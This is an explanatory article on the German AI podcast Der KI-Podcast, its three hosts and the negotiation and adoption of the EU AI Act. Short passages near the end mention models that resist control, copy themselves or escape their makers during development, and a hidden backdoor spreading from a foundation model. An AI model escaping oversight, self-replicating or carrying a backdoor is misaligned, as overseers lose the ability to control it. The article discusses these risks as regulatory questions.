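# Fritz Espenlaub and Der KI-Podcast on the EU AI Act, from negotiation to implementation

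## The hosts, the podcast and the law

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Germans call it the KI-Verordnung or the KI-Gesetz. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments settled its text in closed negotiations (the trilogue) in 2023. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages after that. Some critics think it gives European companies too much paperwork, while others think it leaves the largest AI developers too free.

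*Der KI-Podcast* ("The AI Podcast") is a weekly German public-radio programme on artificial intelligence. Its hosts, Fritz Espenlaub, Gregor Schmalzried and Marie Kilg, have explained AI to a German-speaking audience since 2023 and have had many opportunities to say whether they find the EU AI Act too strict or too weak.

### The hosts

Espenlaub had a background in economics before going into technology journalism. ILB's *Fritz Espenlaub* (2026), a guest biography from the International Literature Festival Berlin, lists a degree in Philosophy & Economics from the University of Bayreuth and work in Paris for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares and advises on economic policy. He then did a traineeship at Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR), Bavaria's public broadcaster, according to Medientage's *Fritz Espenlaub*, a speaker page from a media conference.

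His most successful work so far is about Silicon Valley rather than Brussels. In 2025 he hosted "Die Peter Thiel Story" for the national public radio station Deutschlandfunk, a series about the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. It has had more than eight million streams, according to ILB. It won the Concordia Award for Press Freedom in 2026, and Deutschlandfunk followed it that year with the six-part "Die OpenAI Story". His agency's page, Marcel Hartges' *Fritz Espenlaub*, also lists a 2026 book with the publisher Droemer, "Das Ende der Welt ist erst der Anfang" ("The end of the world is only the beginning"). Melissa Chan interviewed him in *Inside Peter Thiel's secretive elite Dialog club* (June 2026) about Thiel's political influence and European worries over American technology companies.

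Espenlaub's background is not evidence of what he thinks about the AI Act. The year he spent on Peter Thiel could lead a reader to guess that he wants tougher rules for American tech firms, but his economics degree and time at the OECD could also suggest that he worries about the cost of regulation.

Schmalzried is a freelance journalist and, according to Accelerate Tomorrow's *Gregor Schmalzried*, leads the podcast's team. He advises companies on generative AI, teaches at Landshut University of Applied Sciences and wrote "Wir, aber besser" ("Us, but better"), which Goldmann published in November 2025, according to Medientage's *Gregor Schmalzried*.

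Kilg is a journalist and product manager who worked on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and helped shape its German-language personality. She then moved to Deutsche Welle, Germany's publicly funded international broadcaster. According to ILB's *Marie Kilg* (2026), she built the central AI team there as Chief AI Officer. The podcast's notes list her as an innovation manager in May 2024 and as Chief AI Officer by that August. By May 2026, Tech Show Frankfurt's *Marie Kilg* described her as an AI adviser and referred to the Deutsche Welle post in the past tense.

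Two of the three hosts, Schmalzried and Kilg, have advised organisations on using AI, and organisations that use AI have duties under the Act. This work gives them practical knowledge of what compliance might involve, but also clients with an interest in lighter rules. That interest is relevant if either host calls the law a burden, though it would not make them wrong.

### The podcast

BR24, the news service of Bayerischer Rundfunk, makes *Der KI-Podcast* with SWR, the public broadcaster for south-western Germany. Both belong to ARD, the association of Germany's regional public broadcasters. New episodes come out on Tuesdays. In their description of the show, reproduced in a podcast directory, the producers promise to take on the large and small questions of the AI revolution and to separate "die Fakten vom Hype" (the facts from the hype). They mention work, education, everyday use and fakes,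 but not law.

The exact date of the first episode is uncertain. The directory listed 103 episodes around the end of July 2025. If they came out about once a week, allowing for some holidays and specials, the podcast started in the summer of 2023 and was running during most of the trilogue.

A typical episode is a conversation between two of the three hosts, and the pairing changes from week to week. The ten episodes with published notes from spring and summer 2024 run from 28 to 42 minutes. Nearly all of them close with a segment on the hosts' own recent use of AI, and the notes usually link to the articles and papers behind the discussion. Espenlaub is a listed host of four of the ten and is named in a chapter title of a fifth. One of his four was a live recording at a youth conference, where he appeared with the podcast's editor, Christian Schiffer, and without the other two hosts. Opinions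 in an episode are therefore those of whoever voiced them, often only one or two of the three hosts.

ILB and Tech Show Frankfurt both call *Der KI-Podcast* Germany's most successful AI podcast, but neither gives a listener figure. Chart positions are better evidence. In late July 2025 the show ranked between third and sixth in Apple's German science chart and between 56th and 73rd among all podcasts there. Rephonic's directory entry for the show, which seems to date from about September 2025, lists a rating of 4.8 out of 5 stars from some 2,600 ratings. That is a large audience for a programme about one technology, though chart positions can't be converted into listener numbers.

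The listener reviews there are mostly warm, and one reviewer praises the show as informative and calm. Another gave it one star and complained that recent episodes sounded like two fanboys discussing their hero, as if OpenAI were the sponsor. One angry review proves little about the show, but "facts versus hype" is the makers' own description of their aim, and at least one listener thought they had missed it.

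### Opinions on public radio

German public broadcasters cannot campaign for or against a law. The Medienstaatsvertrag, the German states' joint treaty on media regulation, requires them to respect objectivity and impartiality and to reflect a broad range of opinion in a balanced way. They may broadcast commentary, but they have to keep it clearly separate from reporting and name the commentator.

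For the hosts, this roughly means that Espenlaub may call a provision of the AI Act foolish on air, as long as listeners can tell he is giving his own opinion rather than reporting news. His opinion does not become his employer's. Nor does every episode need a rebuttal, since balance depends on everything a broadcaster offers. A chatty podcast is hard to classify as either reporting or comment, because the same two people explain a rule and react to it within a minute.

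Talking to Lena Kronenbürger in *AI in newsrooms Between a tool and a turning point*, Schmalzried argued that audiences will trust journalism with a recognisably human perspective. Perspective "doesn't necessarily mean sharing an opinion", he said, but it should make clear who is speaking. He said the podcast had been built around that idea, with recognisable voices whose background listeners would understand.

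On that approach, a host can spend half an hour on a regulatory question and be entirely open about where they come from without ever giving a verdict, so silence about the Act would tell us very little. The episode titles tell us little too. Nine of the ten from 2024 are questions, including whether AI could kill us all and whether an AI would win the team's football betting pool. A title about whether something should be banned fits this usual style and doesn't imply that the hosts favour a ban.

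The treaty's duties fall on the broadcasters, and the hosts also publish elsewhere. Schmalzried had a monthly column in the business magazine *Brand Eins*, according to his festival speaker profile, 1E9's *Gregor Schmalzried* (2024). Reletter's *Gregor Schmalzried* records 85 issues of his newsletter on AI and media. If one of the three has written a blunt paragraph about the AI Act, it is more likely to be in a column or newsletter than in the show notes of an ARD podcast.

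### What the record contains

The evidence for the hosts' views is limited to show notes, interviews and biographies, with no episode recordings or transcripts. The show notes contain a summary, chapter times and links. They show what the hosts chose to discuss and what they had been reading, but almost never what anyone concluded.

The fullest part of the record is the ten sets of notes to *Der KI-Podcast* from 30 April to 27 August 2024. The AI Act does not appear in any of them, though several cover related subjects. The 7 May episode is about whether chatbots should answer every question, the 14 May episode is about the fear of a superintelligence out of control, and the 4 June episode directly raises the regulation of lifelike chatbots. The only law linked in the notes is Germany's law on autonomous driving. The list has no entries between 18 June and 20 August, so it does not cover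 the week in which the Act entered into force.

Rephonic has shortened summaries of four episodes from late summer 2025, about smart glasses and billion-dollar deals, self-improving AI, children who talk to ChatGPT, and software for business decisions. They don't mention the Act either. With these four, the available notes cover fourteen of the 111 episodes the directory had counted by then, about one in eight. No comparable run of notes covers the 2023 negotiations, the months from September 2024 to the summer of 2025, or 2026. The hosts may well have devoted one or more episodes to the Act in a month for which the notes are missing.

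The hosts' interviews are weak evidence of their views on the AI Act, since they discuss AI and power, or AI and work. Schmalzried's conversation with Kronenbürger is about newsrooms and does not mention the Act. Kilg spoke to Lisa Priller-Gebhardt (2023), in *KI becomes kind of a virtual sparring partner*, in April 2023, during the legislative process, but the subject was what ChatGPT could do for journalism and what risks it carried. Espenlaub's appearance with Chan was about Thiel.

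### How the AI Act sorts AI

Most of the Act regulates AI systems according to what they are used for, and much less according to the technique behind them. The more a use could harm people's safety or rights, the stricter the rules, up to a complete ban. A company could build a spam filter, a customer-service chatbot and a program that ranks job applicants on the same language model, and each product would be subject to a different set of duties.

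The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell their systems in the EU or if people there use the systems' output. It distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the *deployer*, who uses it professionally. Most of the obligations apply to providers.

**Prohibited practices.** The Act bans a short list of AI uses. One is social scoring, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits when the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A plausible case would be a city refusing a family housing because an algorithm had marked the parents down for unpaid parking fines. An ordinary credit score based on repayment history falls into the next category instead, because the data are relevant to the decision. Plattform Lernende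 Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024), a briefing from a German expert network on AI, gives real-time biometric surveillance in public spaces as its example of a forbidden use. The actual ban is narrower. It applies to police use and has exceptions, for instance for finding a kidnapped person or stopping an imminent terrorist attack. The maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

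**High-risk systems** are legal, but providers must meet requirements before selling them. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a medical device, or if it serves one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, which include hiring, credit, education, policing, migration and the courts. The provider of a program that ranks job applications, for example, must assess and reduce the risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and design the program so that a human can understand and overrule it. The employer who buys it must assign a competent person to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use. For most of the listed purposes, the provider checks its own compliance, with no outside inspector.

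The high-risk category extends to schools. A podcast episode from Baden-Württemberg's teacher-training service, Lehrerfortbildung BW, has a chapter on why AI in education is often high-risk. The category covers systems that grade exams or decide on admission, but not one that helps a teacher find worksheets.

**Transparency duties.** The Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form, and deepfakes must be disclosed as artificial or manipulated, as TU Darmstadt's *New Podcast Episode* (2026) explains. The duties also apply to journalism, the hosts' own trade. AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest must be labelled unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.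 Schmalzried told Kronenbürger that he would find it perfectly fine for journalists to prompt an AI and edit what it produces instead of writing sentence by sentence. Under the Act, a newsroom that works this way and really does the editing would not have to label the result.

**Everything else** includes the spam filter and most AI systems in everyday use. The risk categories add no duties for them. Other laws, such as those on data protection or copyright, still apply. *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), from the German parliament's research service, states in a heading that the AI Act is not a complete and final regulation of the field.

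Plattform Lernende Systeme says this design protects fundamental rights, gives companies legal certainty and may make "KI made in Europe" a selling point, but it warns that the law could hold back innovation. Much of the dispute over whether the Act is too strict concerns how many harmless products fall into the high-risk category and how much the paperwork costs a small firm. Critics who consider the Act too weak tend to point to the exceptions to the bans and the providers' freedom to check themselves.

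Sorting by use requires knowing what a system is for, but the model behind ChatGPT can be used for nearly anything. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. These rules apply to the model itself, whatever people later build on it, and are stricter for models trained with the most computing power.

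## The dispute over foundation models and the December 2023 deal

The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no clear place for a model like the one behind ChatGPT. Palmstorfer's slides from August 2023, *Der AI Act*, class the draft as product safety law. Such laws start from what a product is for. A lift manufacturer, for example, knows that the lift will carry people, tests it for that use and is responsible for the result. The duties for an AI system likewise depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider had in mind.

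A large language model has no intended purpose in that sense. A small software firm that built a program for ranking job applicants on OpenAI's model would have been the provider of a high-risk system. It would have had to check the training data for bias and document how the system worked, without access to the training data or the inside of the model. OpenAI had access to both, but the draft gave it no duties as the model's maker.

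ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the draft was already a year and a half old. That December, the member states' governments adopted a position extending the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes. But they left the details to a later Commission decision, and a provider could avoid the requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions.

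Parliament went further in its position of 14 June 2023, which ran to 771 amendments. It included an Article 28b for the makers of foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Before releasing such a model, a company would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with the involvement of independent experts. It would also have had to check its training data for bias, test the model's performance and security, and give usable documentation to the firms building on it. Makers of generative models would have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Article 28b applied to all foundation models regardless of size, including open-source models, which anyone may download and modify.

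### Three governments object

In the autumn the negotiators seemed to be heading for a compromise with stricter rules for the largest models. Then Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for any foundation model. On 10 November Parliament's representatives broke off a technical meeting because of this opposition.

The three governments set out their position in a joint paper, which reporters obtained about a week later. The governments wanted “mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct” for foundation models, according to the Reuters report *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (Inquirer Technology, 2023). The rules for applications would remain binding.

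Their main reason was that the danger comes from how people use a model. TechInformed quotes the paper as locating the risks in “the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself”. For example, a model can affect a loan applicant only after someone builds a lending program on it and a bank uses that program, and the Act already had rules for both the developer and the bank. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the governments also objected to writing untested norms into law. This was a reasonable worry in 2023, when few people had experience evaluating such models and a method fixed in a statute would have been slow to change.

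Agence Europe reported that, under the code of conduct, developers would publish technical data sheets with information on their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. The code would follow principles that the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima process on AI, and a European body would draw up guidelines. The code would be mandatory, but developers who ignored it would face no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

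Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, and Mistral, in Paris, had an interest in this outcome because they were building foundation models to compete with much larger American firms. Aleph Alpha had just announced an investment of more than $500 million from backers including Bosch and the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was advising Mistral. Verfassungsblog (2023) wrote that the three governments had acted under pressure from the two companies.

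The companies' best argument was that a firm with a few dozen employees would have to write much the same documentation as Google, with far less revenue to pay for it. Both governments also wanted Europe to have its own models, and feared that it would end up paying Californian companies to use theirs. The paper's argument about applications isn't wrong just because the companies stood to gain from it, but their interest helps to explain why the governments took it up so late, more than two years into the legislative process.

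### The case for binding rules

AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November, warning that dropping foundation models from the Act would weaken it or cause it to fail. Verfassungsblog called the plan "regulation-washing" because no outsider would check whether companies kept their promises.

The fullest arguments come from a press briefing on 7 December, during the final negotiations, transcribed in Science Media Center's *AI Act* (2023). The law professors Philipp Hacker and Sandra Wachter both argued there for binding duties. Hacker objected to self-regulation because companies can withdraw from it, as Elon Musk had done at Twitter. (Twitter had left the EU's voluntary code against disinformation that May.) Without penalties, a mandatory code would have been only slightly harder to leave than a voluntary one.

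Wachter disputed the claim that the risks lie only in applications. She compared a foundation model to a mountain spring that supplies many households. If the spring contains lead, it makes little sense to require a filter in every home and leave the spring untreated. A biased model passes its bias on to every product that firms build on it, and the model's maker is best placed to fix that bias. She wanted duties to cover both the model and its uses. Developers had also argued that they could not foresee the risks of a model with so many uses. Wachter found this defence strange, because a technology whose risks nobody can foresee sounds like a high-risk technology by definition.

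The spring analogy is a good answer to the three governments on bias and security flaws, because those are in the model itself. It works less well for harms that depend on how and where the model is used. However careful OpenAI was, it could not tell a bank whether the bank's staff were overruling the lending program often enough. But Parliament had never proposed to drop the rules for applications, so it didn't need the analogy to cover every harm.

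Hacker cited a new study by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. It estimated that developing a top model costs about €60 million and that complying with Parliament's rules would cost about 1% of that, or some €600,000. Hacker thought Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford this, especially as the rules mostly required what careful developers did anyway. He said that companies wanting to compete at the top level have to accept its rules.

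The 1% figure applies only to top models. A company training a much smaller model spends far less on development, but some of the paperwork costs the same, and Article 28b would have applied to that company too. The critics of Parliament's text were right about this, but their own plan had a similar problem. At a later briefing, published by Science Media Center (2024), one speaker said that compliance costs were no obstacle for start-ups developing top foundation models but a considerable one for small and medium-sized firms. Many of those firms build applications, and the three governments wanted to keep the binding rules for them while lifting the rules for the better-funded companies that supplied their models.

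### The compromise

Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council in the second half of 2023 and so negotiated for the member states. On 28 November it proposed light transparency and copyright rules for every foundation model, and further safety requirements for the most powerful ones.

The last round of talks began on 6 December. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) counted 36 hours of negotiation before the breakthrough on the evening of 8 December, and the law professor Domenik Wendt, in ZEVEDI's *Der AI Act der EU* (2024), mentions reports of up to 22 hours of talks in a day. The negotiators had reached a political agreement, but Belitz and Hembt noted in *Key insights from the political agreement on the AI Act* that no consolidated text existed yet. Officials spent the following weeks writing one. It uses the term "general-purpose AI models" where the negotiators had said "foundation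 models".

The provider of any general-purpose model has to write technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for authors who have opted out of having their work used as training data, and has to publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties but not from those on copyright and training content. Hacker had wanted open-source models to meet all the minimum standards, arguing that people can do the same dangerous things with them.

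**Models with systemic risk.** Providers of the most capable models must meet all of these requirements and others, and the open-source exemption does not apply to them. They must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave (red teaming). They must also assess and reduce risks on a European scale, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Wachter had warned against relying too much on red teaming. She compared it to inspecting a house by questioning the doorman, because testers question the model from outside and cannot look inside it. She and Hacker both wanted a right of access for independent researchers, like the one in the EU's law on online platforms, but the AI Act does not contain one.

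Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to reduce risks, but the final law requires this only of those whose models pose systemic risk. Heinze (2024) concludes that the regulation of foundation models shrank to the models with systemic risk. That is right about safety but a little too strong overall, because copyright and documentation duties also apply to other models.

The three governments lost on the principle, because the law sets binding rules for foundation models and backs them with fines. Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) observed that the deal departed in some respects from what Berlin had wanted. The governments did better on the details. The law keeps codes of practice as a way for providers to show that they are meeting their obligations, and the heavier duties fall on very few companies, determined by a single numerical threshold.

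### The threshold of 10^25

The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one basic calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The threshold refers to the total number of operations in the training, not the computer's speed.

A common approximation gives the total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

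Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under two thirds of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. With 405 billion parameters and the same training data, the total is about 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. Both examples are close to real models that Meta released in 2024. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

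Spain had originally proposed 10^26, which would have spared both example models the extra duties, while Hacker wanted 10^24, which would have covered both. Hacker feared that the Spanish threshold would miss even GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and doubted whether any model would ever reach it. He was probably right about GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25, but by similar estimates xAI's Grok 3 passed 10^26 in early 2025.

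The compromise placed very little burden on Mistral at the time. Its first model, from September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters and would have needed nearly 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 floating-point operations.

Training compute is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep getting more capability from the same number of operations, so a model below the threshold today may be more capable than one that exceeded it two years ago. The law partly allows for this. A provider can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can move the threshold or designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users. Compute is still useful because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can measure "systemic risk" directly.

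### Facial recognition and the high-risk filter

With foundation models apparently settled, the negotiators turned to biometric surveillance on 7 December. Parliament wanted a complete ban on real-time facial recognition in public spaces, while the governments wanted the police to be able to use it. They compromised on a ban with exceptions, under which the police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Parliament also obtained a ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Wachter had recommended such a ban at the briefing.

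Wachter had less success opposing a filter in the high-risk rules. The filter lets a provider avoid most of the duties by deciding that its system poses no significant risk, even if the system belongs to one of the listed areas. She expected this to lead to legal uncertainty and evasion. The filter stayed in, but a provider that uses it has to document its reasoning and register the system.

### The podcast in the second half of 2023

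*Der KI-Podcast* was on air by then. In the 16 August episode, *Lösen wir mit KI die Klimakrise?*, Espenlaub and Kilg (2023) discussed whether AI could solve the climate crisis. Espenlaub was still a trainee at BR. The show notes list examples of AI in use, including systems that detect illegal logging in rainforests or help aircraft find better routes. They also cover whether there is enough time and energy for AI at all, and link to research on ChatGPT's emissions and water consumption and to tools for estimating the emissions of one's own AI system.

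The notes don't mention the AI Act, but the negotiators were arguing about the same energy use. Parliament's Article 28b would have required developers to design their models to use less energy. The final law only requires providers to document a model's actual or estimated energy consumption and show the figure to the authorities on request. The public has no right to see it.

There is no known statement about the AI Act by Espenlaub, Kilg or Schmalzried from June to December 2023, so there is no claim from that period to check against the agreed text.

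## Adoption in 2024 and the question of what to forbid

On 22 January 2024 Luca Bertuzzi, the technology editor of the news site Euractiv, posted the complete text of the AI Act online, a day after the member states' governments received it. *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*, a report from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes an 892-page table with the agreed wording next to the Commission's draft and the two negotiating positions. Laura Caroli, an adviser in the European Parliament, then posted a more readable 258-page version. The governments' ambassadors planned to vote on 2 February, so their experts had less than two weeks to read the text.

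### The last objections

France spent those days looking for allies. A law of this kind fails in the Council if at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population refuse to support it. Germany, France and Italy together have almost half the population, so they could have blocked the law with any fourth country. Hungary had already announced that it did not want the law.

At a briefing on 25 January, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), Philipp Hacker put the chance of adoption at 85%. Hacker, one of the law professors who had argued for binding rules for AI models in December, thought Germany would lose too much political capital by siding with Hungary. A postponement would probably have pushed the vote past the European elections in June, and Hacker quoted a Brussels saying that anyone who wants a law later does not really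 want it.

KI Bundesverband (2024), the association of German AI companies, disliked the Act's definition of AI but asked whether the Act's failure might do more damage, since firms could then face months of uncertainty about which AI products they could introduce.

The main opponent in Berlin was Volker Wissing, the digital minister, from the business-friendly Free Democrats. His coalition partners did not share his objections, and he dropped them on 30 January. He had campaigned "until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules", he said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024), and he promised to avoid double regulation when Germany put the Act into practice. It is unclear what he got in return. He claimed improvements for small and medium-sized businesses but gave no details (Ersen, Rinke and Chambers, 2024, *Germany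 to approve EU's planned AI act*). His spokesman said the ministry had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act does not apply to the use of AI in medical devices, according to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*. The adopted law still treated AI in many medical devices as high-risk.

That left France, whose government was divided. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that the economy ministry opposed the text, while the culture ministry wanted its protection for copyright holders and the interior ministry was content with its exceptions for the police. Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency, refused to reopen the deal. On 2 February all 27 ambassadors approved it. France feared that the law was too restrictive and attached "strict conditions", including a review of the threshold for models with systemic risk. Austria, which feared that parts of the law were too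 weak, recorded its concerns about the police exceptions.

Parliament followed on 13 March, with 523 votes in favour, 46 against and 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Ministers gave the final approval on 21 May. Thierry Breton, the responsible EU commissioner, said Europe was speaking with one voice on AI, adding, "And no, it's not a cloned one", according to Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The EU published the law on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August.

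On the day of the ministers' vote, *Der KI-Podcast* released an episode in which Schmalzried and Kilg discussed how "woke" AI should be. Two weeks later, the podcast covered a question about regulation.

### Should we ban artificial people?

Espenlaub and the podcast's editor, Christian Schiffer, recorded the 4 June episode, "Sollten wir künstliche Menschen verbieten?" ("Should we ban artificial people?"), at the youth conference TINCON, where the audience joined the discussion. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-4o, a model with a voice that joked and almost flirted with users.

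According to the show notes, the more lifelike a chatbot is, the more hype it generates and the more money it brings in. The notes also raise the questions of why people find humanlike AI so fascinating and whether society should regulate companies that use this fascination to sell products. They say the voice makes "us" thoughtful, which expresses mild unease, but this can't be attributed to Espenlaub because the notes are unsigned. They include neither his nor Schiffer's answer to the question about regulation.

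One of the linked articles is about teenagers who befriend chatbots. Another is about how much OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likes *Her*, a film in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. The episode's title probably comes from the third, "The Problem With Counterfeit People", which the American philosopher Daniel Dennett published in *The Atlantic* in May 2023. Dennett died in April 2024, a few weeks before the recording.

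Dennett compares fake people to counterfeit money. The law punishes people who forge banknotes and people who knowingly pass them on, because everyone who uses money depends on being able to trust it. AI now lets anybody create fake people who pass for real online. In passages quoted in *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, he called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and said that, unlike nuclear bombs, they can reproduce. Even if people learn to spot the fakes, he argued, the constant suspicion will damage trust. Democracy also depends on the informed consent of citizens, and fake people who exploit our fears could talk us into opinions that make us still easier to manipulate.

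Dennett therefore wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on. He proposed a watermark for AI output, similar to the pattern of small circles on banknotes that many photocopiers recognise. Makers of phones and computers would install software that detects the mark and warns the user. He wanted "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled the watermark, and he wanted developers to be liable for misuse of their products and of anything built from them.

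Some Daily Nous readers thought this clashed with Dennett's philosophy. He had long argued that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps to predict what it does. They asked how he could call a chatbot a fake person if it is useful to treat it as a person. Another reader answered that whether a machine has beliefs is a separate question from whether it may pose as a human. That seems right, because a machine that phones someone and pretends to be their niece is deceiving them whether or not it has beliefs.

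### What the Act says about lifelike chatbots

On this reading, Dennett's main target was deception, and a chatbot that openly presents itself as a machine is not counterfeit. Article 50 of the AI Act is fairly close to this position, since it requires chatbots to be disclosed by the start of the first conversation. The machine-readable marks the Act requires for generated content also resemble Dennett's watermark, although phone makers have no duty to check for them. On 20 August, Schmalzried and Kilg's notes for the first episode listed after the Act entered into force linked to an article about a watermark that OpenAI had developed for ChatGPT's text but not released. Under the Act's original timetable, the marking duty would not start until August 2026.

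The Act's penalties are much milder than those Dennett wanted. A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and compensation for damage is left to other laws. The Act also mostly doesn't cover private individuals. Hacker explained at the January briefing that they remain subject to ordinary law, which treats an insult the same whether or not someone wrote it with AI. A person who runs a fake human on a hobby forum without defrauding or insulting anyone may be breaking no law, though Dennett would have made that a crime.

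Neither approach does much to address the question Espenlaub and Schiffer put to their audience. Someone who picks a flirtatious voice in ChatGPT knows that it is software, and teenagers with a chatbot friend usually know this too. The company has therefore complied with Article 50, but it can still use the voice to sell subscriptions.

Article 5 contains the Act's outright bans. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to do something they would not otherwise have done, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company need not have intended this. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative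 technique.

Suppose a companion app tells a lonely 15-year-old that her virtual friend will be heartbroken unless she buys the premium version. The app is exploiting her age, and she may well pay when she otherwise wouldn't. If the subscription costs €10 a month, a regulator would struggle to call the harm significant, and Article 5 probably would not apply. EU consumer law against unfair commercial practices has no such threshold and might apply. If the app got her to spend thousands of euros, or to stop eating, the Article 5 ban would be much more likely to apply. So the Act regulates companies that sell products through humanlike AI, but it forbids the practice only in extreme cases.

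### Could an AI kill us all?

In their episode of 14 May, three weeks before the TINCON episode came out, Schmalzried and Kilg discussed whether an AI could kill everyone. Espenlaub is in the production credits but did not host that episode.

The chapters begin with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys humanity in pursuit of it. They then cover alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended, and the origins of the fear of AI. About six minutes are on whether the danger is real or "Spinnerei" (roughly, crackpot nonsense). Most of the links on the subject are about the fear's history, from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning. It isn't clear from the notes which answer the two hosts preferred.

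The AI Act's preamble lists risks that deserve attention in the most capable models, including difficulty controlling models that are not aligned with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Providers of models with systemic risk must look for and reduce such dangers, and the Commission can order a provider to restrict a model or take it off the market.

The Act leaves large gaps, however. A company needs no permit to train or release a model, and in 2024 nobody had a reliable test of whether a model was aligned. The Act also regulates products and not research and development, which BMWK (2024), Germany's economics ministry, listed as a success of the negotiations. This exemption makes sense for a university laboratory, but an AI might escape its makers' control during development, before there is any product to regulate.

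At the briefing, Hacker instead wanted the law to concentrate on the few areas where AI could do serious damage to society, naming biological and chemical terrorism and cybersecurity. A hidden backdoor in a foundation model, for example, would spread to every product built on it. These dangers come from people who misuse or attack AI, and the systemic-risk duties suit such dangers better because a developer can test whether a model helps with a specific task. The podcast had touched on a related question on 7 May, in an episode whose chapter titles name Kilg and Espenlaub. The episode notes link to a study by the research organisation RAND on whether language models give more dangerous information about bioweapons than Google. RAND found no significant difference for the models of that time.

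### Too strict and too weak

Within a few minutes, Hacker said that the Act was too strict on medical software and too lenient on the police. The two complaints are consistent because they concern different rules, so "too strict or too weak?" may have no single answer. None of the podcast's three hosts is on record in 2024 with either complaint. The notes to the June episode come closest. They include the question of whether lifelike chatbots should be regulated more tightly, but don't answer it; a yes would have amounted to calling the Act too weak.

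The complaint about medical software was that the AI Act overlapped with existing rules. Medical devices, banking and insurance already had detailed rules, and Hacker thought the negotiators had added the Act without fitting it to them. A manufacturer of diagnostic software could end up proving much the same thing twice. The Act does let manufacturers combine its tests and paperwork with those their sector already requires, and its high-risk rules were to start a year later for products like medical devices than for other uses. How much work this would save them depended on technical standards that did not yet exist.

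Björn Ommer, a computer scientist whose group helped to invent the image generator Stable Diffusion, warned at the same briefing that small firms might need more lawyers than developers, though he admitted this was a little polemical. Large companies have legal departments that can treat the Act as routine work. For a start-up, vague rules are themselves a risk, because it can't tell investors what the law will allow. In *AI Act noch viele Fragen offen* (2024), Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, also complained of open questions and urged the government not to repeat the mistakes it had made with data protection law.

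BMWK answered that the government had kept the obligations limited and had proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. The Act also gives small firms simpler documentation forms and lower maximum fines. Ommer welcomed the special treatment but pointed out that the text did not explain how it would work. On the evidence of early 2024, his argument was stronger, because no country had yet built a sandbox that could save companies money.

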